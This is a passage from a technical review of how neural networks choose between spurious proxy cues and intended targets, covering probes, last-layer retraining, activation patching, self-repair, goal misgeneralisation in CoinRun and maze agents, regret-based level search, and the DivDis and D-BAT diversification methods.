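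Models pretrained with different seeds can also differ in ways that appear only after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test examples mixed the two. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

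### An unstable recipe or a divided network

Zhao and colleagues' networks show why differences between networks trained with the same recipe must be distinguished from inconsistency within a single network. With their six-layer recipe, the rule a network learns depends on the seed, but most of the individual networks follow a single rule consistently. Their three-layer networks resemble one another, but each is inconsistent in the rule it follows.

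In the yellow-line setting, three recipes could all produce agents that choose the gem over the red line half the time on average:

| What the recipe produces | Share of gem choices in each run | Margin for the gem in one maze |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-only agents in half the runs, shape-only agents in the rest | 100% or 0% | 1 or −1, the same in every maze |
| Evenly split agents in every run | 50% | 0 |
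| Agents that use colour in some mazes and shape in others | 50% | 1 or −1, depending on the maze |

Distinguishing the first recipe from the other two requires several training runs, reported individually rather than as an average. Distinguishing the second from the third requires scores for individual inputs, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the three-layer networks' 70% comes from an uneven mixture of the two rules on every sentence or from different rules for different sentences.

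Since some networks switch rules during training, it helps to test several saved versions from the same run. *Sometimes I am a Tree* measures this switching by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging how much its accuracy on conflict sentences changes between tests. When the copied training sentences had varied structures, the runs with little change ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the conflict sentences, while runs that kept changing ended in between.

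Most large language models are too expensive to pretrain repeatedly, so their developers can't measure how much the seed matters. Fine-tuning one pretrained model with many seeds is much cheaper, but it probably understates the variation. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to use gender similarly, especially on the pronoun task. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 seeds each and found that the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in models of borderline quality.

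## Looking inside the network for cues it encodes and cues it uses

An agent that always picks the yellow gem over the red line may have no information about shape, or it may encode shape and give it no weight. Its choices look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine its activations to tell which is true. The difference matters because correcting an agent that encodes shape may only require new weights in its last layer.

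### Three tools

Suppose the last hidden layer of a yellow-line network has one unit that encodes colour and one that encodes shape, and the output layer gives the colour unit a weight of 1 and the shape unit a weight of 0.

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to predict a cue while the network stays fixed. A probe for shape would be perfectly accurate here, because it can read the shape unit.

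In *last-layer retraining*, researchers keep the rest of the network unchanged but replace the output layer with a new one, trained on examples where the cues vary independently and the labels follow the target. If the target is shape, the new layer does not use the colour unit, and the agent goes to the red line. The new layer is a linear probe trained on the network's own task.

In *activation replacement*, also called activation patching, researchers run the network on one input but overwrite some activations with values recorded on another input, called the donor. They then measure how much the output changes.

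| Test | Result for this network | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for shape | 100% accurate | The network encodes shape |
| Retrain the last layer | Conflict cases now follow shape | The network encodes shape in a form an output layer can use |
| Replace the colour unit | The output reverses | The output relies on this unit |
| Replace the shape unit | No change | The output did not need this unit on these inputs |

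Only replacing activations tests whether the network relies on a component, and that component may carry several cues. To find out which cue matters, experimenters should use donor inputs that each differ from the original in one cue. If a donor differs only in colour, any change in the output must come from colour information in the replaced activations.

Probes and retraining also need examples that separate the cues. If every line is yellow, a probe for lines could read the colour unit and still be right every time. A flexible probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. So a common control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes.

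### Encoded but outweighed

The best-known evidence that failing networks encode the target comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used the photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 were conflict cases, about 5%. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet on this set and on versions with more conflict cases or none. They then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey, and recorded accuracy in the group where the network did worst:

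| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background independent | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Agree in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always agree | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The original output layer produced the answers on the grey images, so they show that the networks already relied on the bird as well as encoding it, although the background often outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's logits for an image were close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the two-cue model.

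The third row is the ambiguous case, in which labeling the training images by bird or by background gives the same labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the target and again removed all conflict cases, accuracy in the worst group was 36.1%. A network that used only the background would have scored near 0% on the bird test and near 100% on this one. If the two experiments produced similar networks, their outputs matched the bird in about 38% of one kind of conflict image and 64% of the other, which is much closer to redundant use of both cues than to exclusive use of one.

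Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Task (proxy) | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
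| Blond hair (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (mentions of demographic groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network with group DRO. It lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on the birds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on the faces, which is expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually right.

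Group DRO and similar methods seem to work mainly by changing the weights in the output layer, rather than by teaching networks to encode the target better. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by retraining the last layer after both ordinary and group DRO training. On the birds, retraining took the ordinary network from 68.8% to 91.1% and the group DRO network from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets of images and text, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining.

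Much of the encoding comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a network that had never trained on the bird data, fitted only a new last layer, and got 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when they trained the whole network on the bird data before fitting the last layer. For a larger network with more pretraining, it was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. The bird results are therefore weak evidence of what a network learns from nearly ambiguous data. Training on the task itself helped more on the other datasets. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive on the birds or on a set of satellite images.

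Weight decay also had different effects on the cues networks encoded and the cues they used. On the face images, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterward. This fits Zhang and Bottou's finding that weight decay can remove features that would be useful elsewhere.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always remove a network's preference for a cue. On images whose shape and texture belong to different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found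 that retrained networks remained susceptible to the spurious cue in medical data, even though the method can improve worst-group accuracy.

### The easy cue has to be wrong sometimes

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a stricter test with networks trained from random weights. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a harder picture, either a digit (7 or 9) or clothing (a coat or a dress). The harder picture always predicted the label. When the 0 or 1 matched the label in 95% or 99% of images, a linear probe on the network could identify the harder picture almost as accurately as a network trained on those pictures alone.

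When the easy digit always predicted the label, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A probe could still read the harder digit with 99% accuracy, and it did well on the clothing too. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to tell 0 from 1, then fitted a new last layer for the harder half. The training task didn't require the harder cue, yet the new layer reached 92.5% on the digits and 92.1% on the clothing. The networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy digit did no better than this control on the clothing, so their high probe score doesn't show that they learned anything about clothing from the task. When the harder half was a photograph of a vehicle and the digit always predicted the label, the probe mostly couldn't read the harder cue.

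The claim that networks "still learn the target" therefore depends on conflict cases. Without them, a network may still encode the target because it is fairly simple or because pretraining supplied it, but the network isn't guaranteed to do so.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) explain why a few conflict cases matter so much. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and a typical cue is the product of certain entries. The more entries in the product, the harder the cue is to learn. In one setting, the proxy is a product of 4 entries and the target is a product of 10. Let *r* be the share of conflict cases.

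Suppose part of the network has learned the proxy as well as the data justify, which means a margin of ln((1 − *r*)/*r*) when the proxy is right. The network then gives the wrong label a probability of *r* on examples where the cues agree and 1 − *r* on conflict cases. These probabilities set the strength of the learning signal, so the average signal left for the target is

(1 − *r*)·*r* + *r*·(1 − *r*) = 2·*r*·(1 − *r*).

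Without the proxy, the signal would start at 1/2. The proxy therefore reduces it by a factor of 4·*r*·(1 − *r*).

| Proxy is wrong on | Share of the learning signal left for the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0% | none |

The calculation assumes that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing, so it describes only the start of learning the target. It also explains why the proxy's complexity matters, since a simpler proxy reduces the signal sooner and for longer.

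Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on fresh examples at every step, and found that the networks learned the target later when the proxy was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, then the delay grew sharply. Even proxies nearly as complex as the target slowed learning. But the networks eventually learned the target completely, even when the proxy agreed with it 99% of the time. When the dataset was limited, the same delay led to worse final accuracy.

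Noise can be an obstacle, as can a shortage of conflict cases. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a model in which both cues are noisy, and finds that ordinary training guarantees a good encoding of the target only if the target is less noisy than the proxy.

### Do the cues occupy separate parts of the network?

In Qiu and colleagues' networks, almost all the hidden units that learned the proxy kept their weights on the proxy's entries, while other units gradually came to respond to the target. The proxy units' weights stayed large long after the network had learned the target when the proxy was usually right, but shrank when it was right only about 60% of the time. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights from the proxy units to the output.

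For image networks, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer once for each cue and found that very few units had large weights both times. This is weaker evidence of separate subnetworks because it concerns only the last hidden layer. The strings also place the two cues in different entries by design, so a unit can easily specialise in one. Yellowness and line shape occupy the same pixels, so the clean split may not hold for them.

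A network can have good reason to keep the proxy after learning the target. Let *t* and *p* again be the amounts that the target and the proxy contribute to the margin. For a fixed *t*, the average loss is lowest when

(1 − *r*)·σ(−*t* − *p*) = *r*·σ(−*t* + *p*).

With 10% conflict cases, the best *p* is 2.2 when *t* is 0. As *t* grows, the best *p* falls and levels off at about 1.1. A network with *t* = 5 and *p* = 1.1 gets every conflict case right, so it seems to use only the target if we look just at its decisions, but its margins depend on both cues. On balanced data, where *r* is 50%, the best *p* is zero, which helps explain why an output layer retrained on such data drops the proxy.

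### A maze network that pursues both cheese and corner

The cheese-seeking agent that Mini and colleagues studied, an image network with 3.5 million weights, is the clearest case of a network whose choice of cue depends on the situation. Three distances helped to predict its choice at the fork: from the cheese to the top-right square, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. The agent became less likely to choose the cheese as each distance grew. Predictions from the three distances were 82.4% accurate, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is about 38% fewer errors. The first distance alone gave 77.3% accuracy, and using six distances instead of three raised accuracy only to 84.1%.

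These statistics show that the situation affects the agent's behavior, but they don't establish that the agent switches between two goals. The agent could instead follow one fixed rule, in which the corner always attracts it equally and the cheese attracts it less from further away. Such an agent would go to nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese without switching goals. Both behaviors count as context-dependent use, and telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

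Mini and colleagues identified by eye eleven of 128 channels as tracking the cheese. In a test on 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a donor maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The walls differed in both kinds of donor, so the 11% measures the effect of everything except the cheese's position. The 29-point gap is the best evidence that the agent relies on these channels for the cheese's position.

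A second measurement was less clear-cut. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only for the eleven chosen channels, as expected. But most of the change they cause occurs even when the cheese hasn't moved, so they probably also carry other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. An average over all squares also includes many where the agent has no real choice.

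The eleven channels are also only part of the mechanism. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and set a single activation in one channel to a high value, which often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. They measured success as the typical probability of each move along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

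The network's redundant encoding of one goal, the cheese, is not evidence that it also pursues a second goal, the corner, because an agent that only ever sought cheese could have just as many cheese channels.

Mini and colleagues found evidence for two goals using a different intervention. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without its cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations as the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They built a "corner vector" in a similar way, by extending the maze's open squares further into the top right, and adding it made the agent more likely to head there. Applying both changes at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two goals at least partly separately. However, adding the cheese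 vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking.

In the replacement test, the agent tended to ignore the donor's cheese when it was far from the corner, just as the agent often ignores real cheese in such places. So the channels probably supply a location, and later parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there or to the corner.

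### Many copies of the same information

Pretrained image networks often encode information redundantly. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50. On CIFAR-10 image classification, a probe using a random 20% of the units came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using the whole layer.

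How many units one can discard depends on the task. A probe could drop 90% of the units on CIFAR-10 and on pet breeds, 50% on CIFAR-100, and only 20% on 102 kinds of flower and still keep at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. If *k* was large enough, a random set of *k* units did about as well as the *k* directions in which the activations vary most. This explains why the choice of units hardly matters. The redundancy fell considerably when the researchers narrowed the layer and retrained the network.

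These results come from probes, so they show only which cues the network encodes, but they also affect how to interpret replacement tests. If a probe can read a cue from 200 random units, overwriting 50 units that carry it will leave many copies intact, and the output may barely change even if the network depends entirely on that cue.

### When later layers compensate

Removing a component from a language model can also be hard to interpret, because later layers can compensate for the loss. Researchers measure this compensation by comparing the component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the correct next word. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they remove the component and let later layers recompute their outputs. If a component adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later layers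 have made up the other 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when an earlier one is disrupted, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. When they replaced the output of one middle attention layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late layers that normally push the leading answer down but now did so less. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause because it would train a network to cope with missing parts.

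Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Compensation was widespread but generally incomplete, though it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from a rescaling step, in which the models divide the final activations by their overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the remaining activations have a larger effect on the logits without any other component taking over the head's role.

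Newer papers disagree about the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes dormant backups that become active when a primary component is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts were active all along. Suppose unit *A* adds 1 to the score and a later unit *B* always subtracts half of *A*'s output, so the score is 0.5. Removing *A* lowers the score by 0.5 instead of 1, so half of the loss seems to have been repaired. But *B* is following the same rule as before, and it has no information of its own about the answer.

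A single deletion can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to their normal value, to a neutral value, to the value for the opposite answer, and to points in between. A backup would stay flat until the signal had weakened enough, then rise. A counterweight should change in a straight line:

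contribution = baseline + γ·(strength of the signal)

where a negative γ means that the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units or directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the two in between with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

This is good evidence of counterweights on that task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 candidates because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components. In a test on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could examine followed the same law. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the larger GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of recovery. It attributed 0.51 of this to remaining components that contributed more, and the rest to released suppression and rescaling.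 The larger contributions could come from backups or from units that had opposed the answer less visibly.

When other components compensate for a removed one, that doesn't show that the model uses a second cue. A backup head may read the same words as the head it replaces, and a component that was offsetting the removed signal responds only to that signal. These experiments show redundancy only among components, because none of them varied two competing cues in the input.

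### Intervening when either cue is enough

Removing one part at a time fails when either of two parts is sufficient, and there is a simple alternative. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two directions of replacement. One starts from a normal run and damages a component. The other starts from a run on a different input, where the output is wrong, and restores a component to its normal value. Suppose the output is right if *A* and *B* are both intact, or alternatively if at least one of them is:

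| Intervention | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Damage *A* only | Output becomes wrong | No change |
| Damage *A* and *B* | Output becomes wrong | Output becomes wrong |
| Restore *A* only | No change | Output becomes right |
| Restore *A* and *B* | Output becomes right | Output becomes right |

Damaging components one at a time finds both *A* and *B* when the network needs both, and restoring them one at a time finds both when either is enough. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, it makes sense to use both methods. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that an automated restoration-only search may discard one of two necessary components because it tests them one after the other.

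To test colour and shape, researchers can replace the colour activations, the shape activations, or both with activations from inputs that differ in the cue being replaced. They then subtract the sum of the two separate effects on the margin from the effect of replacing both. If the network adds the cues' contributions to the margin, the difference is zero, however evenly it relies on them. If either cue alone is enough to keep the margin at its full value, replacing one cue has no effect, but replacing both has a large effect.

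When either of two parts is enough to produce an output, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite in a model of gene activity, but interprets it as redundancy. Removing two related features together had 74% of their summed separate effects, and removing three had 59%. One would see a joint effect smaller than the sum if each part were necessary, or if the output had little further to fall.

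When there are too many components to test every combination, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each component's effect in the intact model and again after removing the parts already known to matter. It then ranks components by how much their effect grows. This can find a backup that has no measurable effect in the intact model.

The choice of replacement values can reverse the conclusion. Some researchers use zeros or an average over the dataset, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that such values may be unlike any the network ever produces. Yavuz found that setting neurons to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. In one of Rushing and Nanda's examples, zeroing an attention head that supported the right word could make that word more likely. Such errors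 are less likely when researchers take replacement values from real inputs, test several signal strengths, and compare the result with a control change of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* used such controls to show that compensation in this vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

If replacing one component doesn't change the network's decision, the network may still use the cue. Other components may carry copies of it, as in the maze network. Later layers may have offset the loss. A second cue may have been enough by itself. A random donor may have had the same cue value as the original input. Or the margin may have fallen, but not far enough to change the decision. A positive result can also mislead researchers who use it to count mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*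 (2026) reports that a search on varied inputs returned sets of components that differed in structure but did the same job.

A null result is more convincing if it holds up in a second search, run after removing what the first search found. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the connections that language models use to distinguish living from non-living things, and found no strong, compact backup. But the paper notes that a backup could be spread over many more connections or appear only with different data. When the cues are a target and a proxy, that data has to include inputs where the two conflict, because a backup that uses the other cue gives the same answer wherever they agree.

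## Changing the training so that the question has an answer

When the training data leave a network free to follow either cue, the most direct remedy is to add conflict cases whose labels or rewards follow the target. In the two-cue model, a single yellow gem labelled "not the goal" is enough to favour the shape-only rule, because the example fits that rule and contradicts the colour-only rule. A real network usually needs more than one such example, because it can memorise a few exceptions.

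### Moving the coin

The best-known test of this remedy uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

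"The end of the level" turned out to be more than one cue. The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. To find out whether the actor was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. A coin in the middle of a level conflicts with both proxies, reaching the wall and moving right, so the designer doesn't need to know which one the agent would have learned.

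Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. Moving it in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and moving it in more levels reduced this further.

They also tested with an invisible coin to measure how often agents hit it by accident, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek later did in their mazes. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a baseline is needed. An agent trained with the coin always at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The gap is much larger than the sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the trained agent was seeking the coin. The study suggests that this agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

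The conflict cases don't have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In mazes, though, agents needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner takes the agent close to any cheese nearby, so the proxy still works fairly well.

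### What the target costs in ordinary accuracy

A network that stops using a proxy usually does a little worse on data where the proxy is right. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) measures this in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of responses which one is better. To reduce reliance on the proxy, it adds ties, which are pairs in which neither response is better. In the two-cue model, training on a tie between two items that differ only in colour teaches the network to give colour no weight. Adding the full pool of ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% on test pairs where the spurious features carry no information, but lowered it from 86.0% to 84.2% on pairs like those in training.

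The choice of ties also mattered. Training with 100 well-chosen ties gave 80.2% accuracy on the uninformative pairs, while the comparison method needed 300 ties to reach that level.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found the same trade-off in two models that answer questions about images. The researchers fine-tuned each model on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions where a spurious cue misleads. The test set used types of spurious cue that were not in the training set. As the share of misleading questions in the mixture rose from 0% to 100%, both models got better at unfamiliar types of misleading question and worse at ordinary questions.

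### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

If conflict cases are possible but rare, the training procedure can look for them itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using *regret*, which is the reward an agent misses out on:

regret in a level = best possible expected reward − the agent's expected reward

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. *Minimax regret* training minimises the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is highest. The mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.001 when only one maze in a thousand has its cheese elsewhere. If a second process chooses the mazes and picks only those with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's regret can be as high as 1.

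Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible reward on any distribution of the available levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy plays every level optimally, and the best possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one it meets after training.

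In practice, the training procedure keeps a buffer of difficult levels and repeats these steps:

1. Draw new levels from the original training distribution, run the current agent on them without training it, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in the buffer.
3. Train the agent on levels from the buffer and update their regret estimates.

In PLR, once the agent has learned to find the cheese in a level, its regret there falls and other levels replace that level. A more elaborate version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used and estimates the agent's regret on the edited copies.

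Using regret instead of reward matters because some mazes have no route to the cheese. A search for the lowest reward would fill the buffer with these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. The regret-based search skips them because the agent's regret in an unsolvable maze is zero.

### Results and a failure

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests with them. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy, but test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most keys are useless. The share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with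 extra runs at 0% and 100%.

Ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels to produce the intended behaviour in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Training for much longer lowered the threshold in the dish world slightly. These thresholds differ enough that CoinRun's 2% should not be treated as a general rule.

In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some at even lower percentages. As intended, the search made the agents train on separating levels much more often than those levels occurred in the original distribution. A higher conflict rate also reduces the total number of examples needed, according to the earlier crossover calculation.

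The method depends on estimating regret, which is hard because the best possible reward is usually unknown. In practice, the estimate uses the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In the key world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When a graph algorithm calculated the true best reward instead, ACCEL worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested.

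The method also depends on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, one of which is that levels separating the goals can be generated. If the original distribution contains no such levels, PLR cannot find any. ACCEL can still succeed if its edits create them, for example by moving the cheese. The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, which is an advantage over checking the data for proxies on a list.

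The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those rare levels, where designers have the least experience. If the reward mistakenly favoured the corner there, an agent that went to the cheese would have high regret in those levels, and the search would train it to go to the corner. Likewise, if the reward came from the engineer who overlooks subtle bugs, the search would concentrate training on the engineer's mistakes.

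### Disagreeing on unlabelled data

Sometimes nobody has labelled any conflict cases, but unlabelled inputs are available from the setting where the network will be used. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use such inputs to learn both rules and then choose between them. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads must fit the labelled training data, but their answers to the unlabelled inputs should be statistically independent:

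loss = training loss of both heads + λ₁ · mutual information + λ₂ · label balance

Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's prediction reduces uncertainty about the other's. The last term stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label.

Rewarding disagreement wouldn't be enough, because one head could always give the opposite answer to the other on unlabelled inputs while depending on the same cue. Requiring the heads' answers to be independent rules this out. If the unlabelled objects include yellow lines, yellow gems, red lines and red gems in equal numbers, the answers of a colour head and a shape head are exactly independent.

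Lee and colleagues choose a head by requesting labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree most. With two possible labels, exactly one head is right in each disagreement, so a few labels are usually enough to identify the better head. If the better head is right in 80% of the disagreements, the wrong head is chosen about 6% of the time with five labels and about 0.4% of the time with fifteen. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, and sometimes needed only one.

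DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group on the photographs of birds, with every conflict case removed from training. The better of two independently trained networks, chosen with the same labelling procedure, reached 36.0%, so the gain came from making the heads differ. DivDis with four labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128. On images that join a digit to a photograph of a vehicle, DivDis got over 75% right, while ordinary training was at chance. That is still well below the 95% that Shah and colleagues reached by training on the photographs alone.

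DivDis did less well on the standard version of the celebrity faces, with 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. A rival method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier network got wrong reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels. Without those labels, it reached only 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train networks one after the other with a method called D-BAT. They train the first network normally. The second has to fit the same training data while giving different answers from the first on unlabelled inputs. They prove that if two cues always coincide in training and the first network uses only one of them, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which one cue appears without the other. For the yellow line, these would be yellow gems and red lines. A network that must contradict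 a colour-only network on both has to follow shape.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data that matched the test data and with data that didn't. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two networks:

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, matching unlabelled data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
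| Digit joined to a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue images | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the vehicle task, the "different" images showed things like frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The drop to 58.0% may illustrate a limitation that Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. If recognising that an image comes from the unlabelled set is easier than learning another cue, the second network can follow the original cue on training images and reverse it on unlabelled ones.

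### What these methods need to know about the test data

The two-cue model explains why the two methods work best with different unlabelled data. A colour network and a shape network agree on exactly those inputs where the cues agree. D-BAT trains for disagreement on every unlabelled input, so the shape network is its ideal result only if the cues conflict in all of them. DivDis trains for independent predictions, which agree half the time when the two labels are equally common, so the shape network is its ideal result if the cues conflict in half of the inputs.

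Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved this for a simple two-dimensional task and found the same pattern on the joined images. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from each method's ideal. When the cues agreed in all the unlabelled inputs, both methods necessarily performed at chance. Choosing between the methods therefore requires knowing roughly how often the proxy fails in the unlabelled data, which is hard to estimate without labels or a known proxy.

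The type of network matters about as much. On the birds and on a set of household objects, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and the best combination differed between the two datasets. Training up to five networks instead of two didn't eliminate this difference.

Benoit and colleagues could even reverse which architecture did better by changing only the unlabelled data. They built a training set in which the true labels coincided with two other ways of labelling the images, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a convolutional network, ResNet18, tends to learn. Then they ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images:

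| In the unlabelled images, the true labels always contradict | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| the rule that the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| the rule that ResNet18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT found the target only when the rule the first network learned was wrong on all the unlabelled images. So the network's own biases still affect the result when training uses disagreement, because they determine which rule the first network learns and therefore which rule the second has to disagree with.

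### Blocking the directions a network has already used

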